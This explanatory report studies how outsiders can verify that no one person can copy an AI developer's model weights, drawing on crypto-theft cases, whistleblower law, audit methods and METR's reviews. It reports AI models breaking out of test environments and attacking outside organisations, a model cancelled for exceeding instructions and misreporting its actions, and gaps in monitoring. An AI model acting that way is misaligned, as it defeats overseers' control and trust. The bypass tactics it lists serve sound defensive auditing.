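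The affair changed the board's membership more than it visibly changed the rule. The directors reversed the dismissal within days, after employees and Microsoft sided with Altman, and those who had opposed him stepped down. A director who discovers a breach may therefore lack the power to act on it.

### Three failures in digital finance

Cryptocurrencies are digital money recorded on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Whoever holds the right secret key can move the money, and usually nobody can reverse the payment. Companies that look after large sums therefore often require signatures from at least k of n keys. Outsiders can watch the money move on the ledger, but they generally cannot see who controls the keys, or whether one person controls several of them.

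**Multichain.** Multichain ran a bridge, a service for moving funds from one blockchain to another. It told customers that it had split its keys into pieces held by separate computers, none of which could move funds alone. In late May 2023, some transfers stalled. On 31 May, the team announced that it could not reach its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and so could not get into the servers it needed for maintenance. This strongly suggested that the keys were less distributed than customers believed, since a system that no single person controls should keep working when one person is absent.

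In early July, more than $125 million left the bridge in transfers that the team could not explain. A week later, Multichain announced that Chinese police had taken Zhaojun away on 21 May, and that the computers holding the pieces of the keys had all been running under his personal cloud account. The company then closed. It did not establish in its announcement who had taken the money, and outsiders had to rely on the company's own statements for much of this account.

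Multichain required several computers to cooperate before money could move, but they were not independent, because one person controlled them all. An inspector who counted the computers would have confirmed Multichain's claim, but might have disproved it by asking who paid the cloud bill.

Another bridge, Ronin, served players of the online game Axie Infinity. Moving money required signatures from five of its nine keys, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four. In November 2021, a community organisation that held another key let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, to help the system cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission, so anyone who gained control of Sky Mavis's systems could still produce all five signatures.

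On 23 March 2022, thieves obtained the five signatures needed to approve withdrawals from Sky Mavis's Ronin network and took about $620 million. The FBI later blamed North Korean hackers. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only on 29 March, after a customer tried and failed to withdraw money. The company says it then raised the requirement from five signatures to eight and began adding keyholders.

The strength of the five-of-nine rule depended on how many separate organisations a thief had to break into. Before November 2021 it was two, because Sky Mavis held four keys and a thief needed one more. The temporary permission reduced it to one. A verifier therefore learns little from a published k and n without the names of the people or systems that can reach each key. At an AI developer, an administrator who can reset the approvers' accounts has the same effect as that permission.

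Ronin also failed to control changes. An exception made for a busy month became a permanent way around the approval rule because it had no expiry date and nobody checked whether it was still in use. An auditor who checked only the written rule would have found nothing wrong.

**Bybit.** On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed North Korea. Transfers from the reserve they emptied needed signatures from several people, and the thieves got them because the signers' screens showed a routine transfer. The instruction they signed actually gave the thieves control of the reserve. Investigators traced the false display to tampered code at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. The separate devices that held the signers' keys showed technical data that was hard to interpret.

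Every signature was valid, and the software enforced the rule as designed. The signers were presumably honest and free to refuse. But they all relied on the same false information, so another signer looking at the same screen would probably have signed too. An AI developer could have the same weakness if approvers see a description of a request but the server runs a separate command that nobody has compared with that description.

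The thieves removed the tampered code within minutes of the theft. Investigators could still study it, partly because a public web archive had already saved a copy. Without a copy held by someone else, the signers' account of what they had seen would have been much harder to confirm. Safe later said it had rebuilt its systems and replaced its credentials.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The time between a failure and its discovery ranged from about an hour to several years.

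| Case | Part of the claim that failed | How it came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's prompt | Enforcement | Users saw strange answers | Hours |
| GPT-4 test in India | Enforcement, possibly coverage | Insiders' accounts, later testimony under oath | About three and a half years until the testimony |
| Claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo | Control of changes | An executive asked the lawyer | Not public |
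| Multichain | Independence | An arrest and a loss | Nearly eight weeks from the arrest to the company's full account |
| Ronin | Independence and control of changes | A customer could not withdraw money | Six days |
| Bybit | Independence, through a shared false display | Money moved on a public ledger | About an hour |

These figures understate how long the rules had been weak. Ronin's leftover permission had been open to abuse for about three months before anyone used it, and Multichain's computers had probably been under one person's account for much longer. Outsiders learned of these flaws only after the money was gone. A public record leads to quick discovery only if someone is watching it and knows which transfers are legitimate. Anyone could have seen $620 million leave Ronin on the public ledger, yet the company missed it for six days.

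Toner and Murati did better because neither waited for visible harm. Each checked a claim that someone had approved or exempted a model with the supposed source. A regulator could do the same by asking approvers, directly and in private, whether they had approved the requests bearing their names. This would catch an invented approval but not the kind of deception used against Bybit, where the signers would have truthfully confirmed their signatures. To catch that, the regulator would also have to compare what each person thought they were approving with what the system did.

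Zhaojun's arrest revealed that Multichain's system depended on one person, a dependence that had been hidden while he was available. A board could test for this safely by asking the chief executive and the chief administrator to stay away for a day and checking whether the approval system still works. If it stops, someone has more control than the rule allows. If it keeps working, they might still have a hidden bypass, so the test can disprove the claim that the rule binds, but not prove it.

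### Protection for staff who speak

When a rule fails without visible consequences, often only employees know, and they sometimes warn of the weakness before it causes harm. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

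This case shows how little an internal warning can achieve when its recipients want to meet a deadline. It was not a failed approval rule, since nothing in the account suggests that the two employees' agreement was required. The public learned of the emails only because workers who were not authorised to speak showed or described them to reporters. Such leaks are strong evidence when they include documents written at the time, because nobody could have shaped those documents to fit later events.

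Employment contracts can keep this evidence inside a company. A confidentiality clause forbids staff to reveal the company's secrets, and an AI developer has good security reasons to want one. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret. OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements that also barred them from disclosing that the agreements existed. Mowshowitz notes that the company threatened to take back the equity of those who refused. For many employees, equity was most of their pay. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

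While such terms are in force, an outsider can learn very little from the silence of former staff. They may have seen nothing wrong, or speaking might cost them a lot of money. A board or regulator can reduce this doubt by asking for the standard exit agreement and a list of everyone who has signed a different one.

California's SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI models, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. A developer may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against one who does. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

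A bypassed approval rule would seldom meet that definition on its own. If an executive secretly makes one copy of a model's weights, an employee may find it hard to show a specific danger on that scale. Reporting a breach of the law is probably the better route. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. It also forbids materially false statements about whether they follow it, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An employee who knows that the company's published two-party rule has an undisclosed bypass may therefore have a breach to report, depending on how much the company put in its framework.

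The law gives special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would usually qualify, but a storage engineer who notices an unapproved copy might not, and neither would an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, which may help the engineer.

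Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or the public, so workers who give internal emails to a newspaper cannot rely on it. Federal trade secret law similarly lets a person disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but not publish it.

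Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to include that person in the briefing. This helps when the accused is the chief executive, but the company still runs the channel, and reporting anonymously offers little protection when only three people witnessed the event.

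Someone whose career is in a small industry may not report wrongdoing even if they are protected from dismissal, so some proposals would add rewards. These are modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would create a similar program for people who report illegal exports of AI chips. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, another federal bill from 2025, would protect more kinds of workers than SB 53 does, including contractors.

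A percentage reward works poorly when fines are small. The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. That might persuade a contractor but would mean little to an engineer with several million dollars in shares. A fixed reward, or one tied to the equity the employee stood to lose, could be larger. But a larger reward would also give people a stronger reason to make weak accusations, or to wait until a small breach had grown into one worth more money to report. A regulator would need technical staff to sort the reports, with access to the company's records.

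### The failures nobody counts

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the number of hidden failures and the number of approval rules in use are both unknown. Six known failures could mean 12 in all if half come to light, or 300 if only one in 50 does. A company with no reported failures may have an excellent rule, or one whose failures outsiders can't see.

The cases that become public are also unusual. OpenAI's difficulties with its safety board came to light through a boardroom fight and a lawsuit financed by one of the world's richest people. Another developer might have skipped as many reviews without giving anyone a reason to testify. Comparing companies by their known failures would therefore penalise those whose staff speak out and whose opponents can afford to sue.

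Cases where a review works can be just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model after tests found that it could exceed users' instructions and fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The cancellation is some evidence that bad results can stop a launch, but it does not show that the rule binds, because a chief executive who agrees with a refusal has no reason to override it.

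The thefts from bridges and exchanges probably make detection look easier than it would be for model weights. Stolen money is missing from its account, and eventually a customer asks for it. Copying weights leaves the original file in place and the model running, so there is no missing file or outage to alert the developer. If the person who made the copy runs it secretly on private chips, there may be no strange output for the public to notice either.

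## How an auditor tests an approval rule

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an auditor who waits for signs of harm may never see any. The auditor has to find ways around an approval rule before someone uses them. Accountants and security testers have tested other controls this way for decades, and most of their methods also work for approval rules. Suppose a developer claims that "no one can copy the weights alone".

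### Defining the act and listing the routes

The claim is too vague to test. "The weights" could mean the finished model or every snapshot from training. Copying could include loading the model onto a new server, which large developers do routinely. "No one" may or may not include a cloud provider's technicians, which Anthropic's staff and critics could not settle from its published standard. A testable version might be: "Since 1 January, no person or program has been able to move any version of this model out of the listed storage systems without approval from two named people, neither of whom made the request."

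The auditor can ask a senior executive to sign that sentence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies, includes signed management statements among the evidence an auditor may need. An executive who has signed cannot easily say later that the question was unclear, though the signature doesn't make the claim true.

Next, the auditor lists every way the restricted act could happen. The tool that staff use to request access is only one of them. An engineer may be able to log in to the storage server directly, restore a backup or read the weights from a machine that serves customers. A technician may be able to remove a drive. Software moves weights between machines without anyone requesting it, and an AI agent may hold the passwords it needs to do the same. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness",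 which means auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system while overlooking a riskier one. One of their examples is a set of custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls, which an approval rule on the developer's own servers does not protect.

The company will supply a first version of the list, and the auditor needs other ways to find what it leaves out. These include cloud bills, network maps and conversations with the engineers who built the systems, who may remember a backup that no document mentions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, reports having audited around 30 AI companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes him as saying that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

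If a company refuses without good reason to open a system to the auditor, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow, and not just leave the system out of the report.

### A good design and a year of operation

Financial auditors ask whether a control would prevent the problem if everyone followed it, and whether it worked throughout the period. A storage server that requires two approvals has a well-designed control, but the control did not work all year if an engineer switched it off for a week in March to move some files. A badly designed control can also have a perfect record, as when staff collect two signatures for every request all year but the server never checks for them.

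SOC 2 reports, in which independent accountants assess a technology company's security controls, come in two types that follow this distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. Some leading AI developers already commission SOC 2 reports, according to Brundage and colleagues, but outside assessment of protections specific to AI, including those for model weights, is much less developed. A clean Type 2 report is useful evidence about an approval rule only if the accountants tested that rule.

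To judge the design, the auditor traces a request from start to finish and looks at what the approver sees at each point. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, has found financial auditors skipping this. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes an audit team that did not consider how incomplete information affected the person operating a control. Bybit's signers had incomplete information when their screens showed a routine transfer. The inspectors also found that some audit teams, particularly at smaller companies, had not tested whether one person could prepare and post an accounting entry without anyone's approval, which is comparable to one person copying a model's weights alone.

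To judge whether the rule worked all year, the auditor starts from the storage system's record of copies, rather than from the approved requests, and traces each copy back to its approvals. The auditor needs to test that record too, because the PCAOB also faults auditors who rely on a system's reports without checking that they are complete and accurate. A simple check is to make a few copies at known times and see whether they all appear in the record.

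### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a fraction p of all copies lacked proper approval. The chance that n copies picked at random all turn out to be in order is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants to know how large p could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the auditor finds no exceptions, the bound is about 4.9% for a sample of 60 copies and 1.0% for a sample of 300. If the company made 10,000 copies in the year, a clean sample of 60 is compatible with nearly 500 improper copies, and a clean sample of 300 with about 100. If one of the 60 is improper, the bound rises to about 7.7%, but the percentage hardly matters by then because the auditor has an actual bypass to investigate.

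An error rate of 1% may be tolerable in expense claims, but a single improper copy of the weights can cause a catastrophe. If one of 10,000 accesses was improper, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. The auditor would need to examine 9,500 accesses to have a 95% chance of catching it. An access that the system never logged cannot appear in a sample of any size.

Since the records are digital, the auditor can use software to match all 10,000 copies to their approvals, which removes the sampling problem but not the logging problem. Repeating a test of an automated check adds little, because a server that refuses a copy with only one approval today will refuse the next 59 as well, unless someone changes the software or its settings. Evidence that an automated rule held all year therefore comes mostly from the record of changes.

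Samples are more useful for studying the human part of the rule. The auditor can pick 60 approvals and ask each approver what they checked, how long it took and what would have made them refuse. Financial auditors often neglect this. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators collects inspection results from national regulators. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) includes 69 cases in which auditors relied on manual controls without enough persuasive evidence that the controls worked. This was the most common fault in the testing of internal controls.

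### Trying to copy the file

The most direct test of enforcement is to try to copy the weights without the required approvals. Security firms call this sort of authorised attack a penetration test. To avoid risking the real weights, the company can store a decoy, a file of random numbers of the same size, under the same protection. Before the test, the auditor and the company agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, when they must stop and who will know about the test. Few people should know, because a team that expects a test can temporarily tighten its controls. If the board is worried about the chief executive, he or she should not know either.

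The claim covers administrators, so the testers need an administrator's access. They can try a request with one approval, an expired approval, or an approval given for a different file. They can have one person approve twice from two accounts, or reset an approver's password and sign in as that approver. They should also use the emergency override and see who receives an alert. If possible, they should run these tests on the live system, because a separate test system may never have had the same settings. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for differences in settings that can make an earlier result misleading.

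If the testers obtain the decoy, the claim is false, but if they fail, they have shown only that the routes they tried were closed to people with their skill and time. Brundage and colleagues likewise note that an attack by a state may succeed where a realistic simulation of one failed. An insider who has spent five years building the storage system also has a large advantage over a team that arrived three weeks ago.

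Usually the company fixes each hole the testers find, and the testers then test again. This is good for security, but a report that gives only the final result can mislead. A hole that the company closed the week before publication may have been open all year, and someone could have used it. The report should therefore say when each hole was closed and, if possible, when it opened.

### Finding out who can change the rule

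Finally, the auditor lists everyone who can alter the rule or the evidence about it. This includes the administrators who control the rule's settings and credentials, and anyone who can install new versions of the approval software or turn off the log. A control in NIST's catalogue, which the security company Tenable reproduces in *Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve before anyone can move or delete the audit records that the organisation has chosen to protect.

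The auditor has to trace each account to a person and each person to a manager, because one person may control several accounts. At Multichain, this would have traced several computers to one chief executive. The auditor can then test control of changes to the rule in the same way as enforcement, by asking an administrator to try to add an approver without anyone else's agreement. The auditor should also check the settings history for changes that were later reversed, since the current settings would not show them.

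### Four levels of assurance

An auditor could spend three weeks or three years on these steps, and readers of the audit need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The level describes the audit, not the company, so a thorough audit could conclude with high assurance that the company's controls are very poor.

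| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Model tests, document review, interviews with key staff | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of models' workings; sample logs; decision records; past incidents | Repeating some company tests; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
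| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. The date for AAL-2 depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

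The proposal's examples mostly concern dangerous abilities, training runs and release decisions, so it takes some extrapolation to apply its levels to the claim that no one acting alone can copy the weights.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the rule, interview the person responsible for it and check that the documents agree. This can reveal a glaring gap, such as a policy that nobody has put into practice. But the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so could conclude little more than that the company has such a rule and says that software enforces it. A short demonstration with a decoy file would strengthen that conclusion considerably, at least for the route demonstrated.

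An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly. For the weights, the auditor could match a sample of copies to their approvals, attack the main storage server and ask engineers how they really get access. Such an audit can find carelessness, basic security failures and differences between policy and practice in the areas it covers. The auditor might fairly conclude that the main server refused every improper request and that the sampled copies had two approvals. They could still miss a server the company had not disclosed, or a long-running effort to hide one.

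Neither level is meant to catch deliberate deception. Even at AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively lying. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about sloppy security, but not to a board or regulator that wants to know whether a chief executive could make a secret copy, because a chief executive who did so would also have a strong reason to deceive the auditor.

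AAL-3 is the first level designed to detect concealment. The auditor may examine any system and watches changes as they happen, so they would probably find a forgotten backup or an administrator's private access route. Collusion among several parties or tampering with the monitoring system can still defeat the auditor. A chief executive is unusually well placed to arrange either, since the people who run the monitoring may be company employees.

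AAL-4 is for a verifier who expects a well-funded company to cheat whenever it can. It borrows from arms control by using several audit teams that share no dependencies, inspections at short notice and rewards for employees who disclose a theft. It also calls for hardware attestation, so that the auditor can check which code a machine has loaded without trusting the company. An auditor at this level could say that no one person can copy the weights without a completely new method of evasion or knowledge of a flaw in well-studied cryptography that others have not discovered. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such an audit was not yet feasible.

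Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If companies follow that advice, audits will not yet establish whether company leaders can bypass the approval rule.

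### How often financial auditors fall short

Company accounts have had outside auditors for well over a century, and many countries now have inspectors who check the auditors' work. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, which raises the rate. Among the audits they picked at random in 2024, about 19% had a fault this serious.

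Results from other countries are similar. In IFIAR's latest survey, which covers the six largest international audit networks, inspectors found at least one significant deficiency in 35% of 836 audits of listed companies, up from 26% three years earlier. Inspectors reported 213 findings about internal control testing, more than on any other subject. This is the part of a financial audit closest to testing an approval rule. They reviewed it in 641 audits and found problems in 88, or 14%.

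A finding means the auditor did too little work to justify the opinion, but the accounts may still have been correct. These figures therefore don't measure how many broken controls auditors miss, which is what a verifier would most like to know. They show that professional auditors often fail to do the work their opinions require, even with detailed standards, large budgets and regular inspections. Auditors of AI companies have none of these advantages yet, so it would be surprising if they did better.

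Inspectors' figures can be unreliable as well. For the four largest US firms, the deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At one of them, Ernst & Young, it fell from 18 of 64 audits to three of 64 in a single year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The firms may have improved, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that over the same period the government replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article estimates the odds that chance alone explains the latest drop at one in 14,000. It suggests that the PCAOB has become more lenient towards the biggest firms, but describes this as speculation about a secret process. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit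 Inspection Results* reports that the PCAOB found fault with about a third of the audits it examined at each of the next two firms, so any leniency did not extend to every firm.

Enron, a US energy company, allowed its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to run private partnerships that traded with Enron, on condition that other senior executives approved each deal. Fastow told the directors that no deal could go ahead without the approval of Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president. After Enron collapsed in late 2001, a committee of its directors found that many of the approval sheets lacked Skilling's signature. The committee also faulted the auditor, Arthur Andersen, for not alerting the board to the weak controls on these deals. Comparing the list of deals with the signed sheets would have revealed the missing signatures.

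### Auditors who depend on the company

Andersen had reasons not to examine Enron too closely. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the firm was judging work it had helped to design for a client it could not easily afford to lose. They report similar pressure on the Boeing employees whom the US aviation regulator relied on to certify Boeing's aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

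An AI company that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same incentive. Making the fee independent of the result helps only a little, because the auditor still hopes for next year's contract. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a low limit would work in AI, where there are only a few leading developers to audit. They would also bar auditors from consulting for the companies they audit, and require a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. But they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of advanced AI, and each restriction shrinks that group. As a compromise, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it.

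A more thorough remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. An insurer that covers a developer's losses would want to know how secure the developer really is, and a regulator could pay auditors from a levy on the whole industry. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse a particular one, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 and make outside payment a condition of AAL-3. They also propose an official body to inspect AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. The dispute over the PCAOB's latest figures suggests that such a body would also need protection from political pressure.

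Auditors can come to depend on a company socially as well as financially. An auditor who works inside the company for months learns its systems but also makes friends there. Chiodo told Krywko that this makes it harder to criticise the company, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would reduce the problem, but they would leave just as they had learned where to look.

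Public commitments have not settled who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord between the White House and AI companies calls for outside assessment without defining who may carry it out or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

### Narrow scope and stale findings

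A company can pass an honest audit by agreeing to a narrow scope. An auditor might confirm that two people must approve every copy from the main storage server, and the company might then advertise that "independent auditors verified our two-party control", even though the audit excluded the backups, the training snapshots and the customer's data centre. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what it excluded and why, and want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something suspicious. For an approval rule, the list of routes would show what was excluded if it noted whether the auditor tested each one. The public version could give only the number of routes in each group, to avoid helping a thief.

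Even a broad audit goes out of date. In its update, the PCAOB faulted an audit team that tested controls partway through the year and did nothing afterwards to find out whether anything had changed. AI companies change their systems much faster than most companies change their accounting. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor's certificate should state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them changes. For two-party control, those conditions could include the version of the approval software, the list of approvers and the places where weights are stored. If the company opened a new data centre, the certificate would lapse until the auditor had examined the site.

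This remedy depends on someone noticing the change. The company could report it, but then the certificate is only as reliable as the company's word. The auditor could return more often, and Desai describes a new service that combines a SOC 2 report with technical tests of AI agents every quarter. For weights, even quarterly visits leave long gaps, because a bypass that opens the day after one visit can stay open for three months. Continuous monitoring would close most of that gap, but it requires a permanent connection into the company's most sensitive systems, and the company will worry that a thief could find it.

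Finding qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since a few million dollars a year is small beside the cost of training a leading model. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. For an approval rule, that means people who know how to run large storage systems and AI clusters, and the developers are trying to hire the same people.

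## What outside reviewers and governments can see at AI companies today

AI developers have let in few outsiders with the skills to test an approval rule, and most of those came to study something else. Their published reviews mainly assess whether AI models are dangerous, not who can copy or release them. The terms of these reviews matter to a verifier because they show what a developer will let an outsider see and how much of it the outsider may repeat. Many of the reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses what developers write about the models' risks.

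### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR published a review of this argument on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, and a veto might have kept the public from ever knowing that the review existed. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

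The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

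Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the internal report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a careful reader of the redacted report would still have come away too optimistic about the monitoring. The same report has hidden caveats on six security controls, and this case is a reason not to assume they are harmless.

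METR's review provides little evidence about who can copy the weights. In the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), model weight security appears in an appendix to the section METR reviewed, among the barriers that might block a misaligned model. A barrier that stops an AI agent may not stop an administrator who can switch it off. Reviewers who only read a report can't find out whether a storage server refuses a request that is one approval short. The review rested on less evidence than even the lowest AI Assurance Level, which calls for interviews and some testing.

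METR had seen more a year earlier, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models in October 2025. It received the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal critique and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. In a March 2026 review of the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had no right to access, and each review depended on what the company agreed to, so access did not grow steadily.

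Even limited access can expose mistakes. METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, and found the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative. Someone checking approval records should look for similar errors, such as an unanswered request that the company later counted as a refusal.

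### Who controlled what the public learned

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw written reasoning, and a range of non-public information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and any of them could leave silently before approving its release.

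Letting companies withdraw from a review without public disclosure can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose reviewers find serious problems at four of ten companies, and two of those four withdraw. The published results would show problems at two of eight companies, or 25%, instead of the true 40%. METR's report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth began the process and dropped out.

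METR also held back somewhat without being told to. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a regulator would want when choosing which developer's approval rule to examine first. METR was unusually candid about these choices, and it stands by its conclusions.

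The terms were tighter in August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited them to one week of activity in July and an agreed list of seven questions, which did not cover how or why the activity had arisen. They planned to spend two days on the premises, and OpenAI later invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. They could not question the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. An investigation of a suspected secret copy could not work under such terms, since the investigators would need to follow the evidence into other weeks and systems.

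Testers with deep access found gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

METR had much wider access to Anthropic for two documents published on 5 November. The first, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

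The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that a reviewer under these terms can still disagree in public. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

| METR's review | What the reviewers could use | What the company controlled |
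|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Its own participation, which it could end silently, and redaction of its own information |
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Records of one week, but not the main model | The period and the list of questions |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Publication, through a veto it did not use, and redactions, of which it made none |
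| Anthropic on research speed, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Redactions, but METR could disclose that they existed |

As METR saw more, the public could check less of METR's reasoning. That may be acceptable, because one well-informed reviewer can be more useful than many readers of a redacted document. But the public then has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence matters more. This should be less of a problem for checking an approval rule than for checking research speed, because counts of requests and refusals would be of no value to a competitor.

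An outside review can also lead a company to recheck its own records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth incident among them. A developer that has to give an outsider a complete list of copies of its weights might similarly discover copies it had forgotten.

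### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, which could include an approval rule. Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what its competitors did. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Anthropic said it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share reasoned conclusions.

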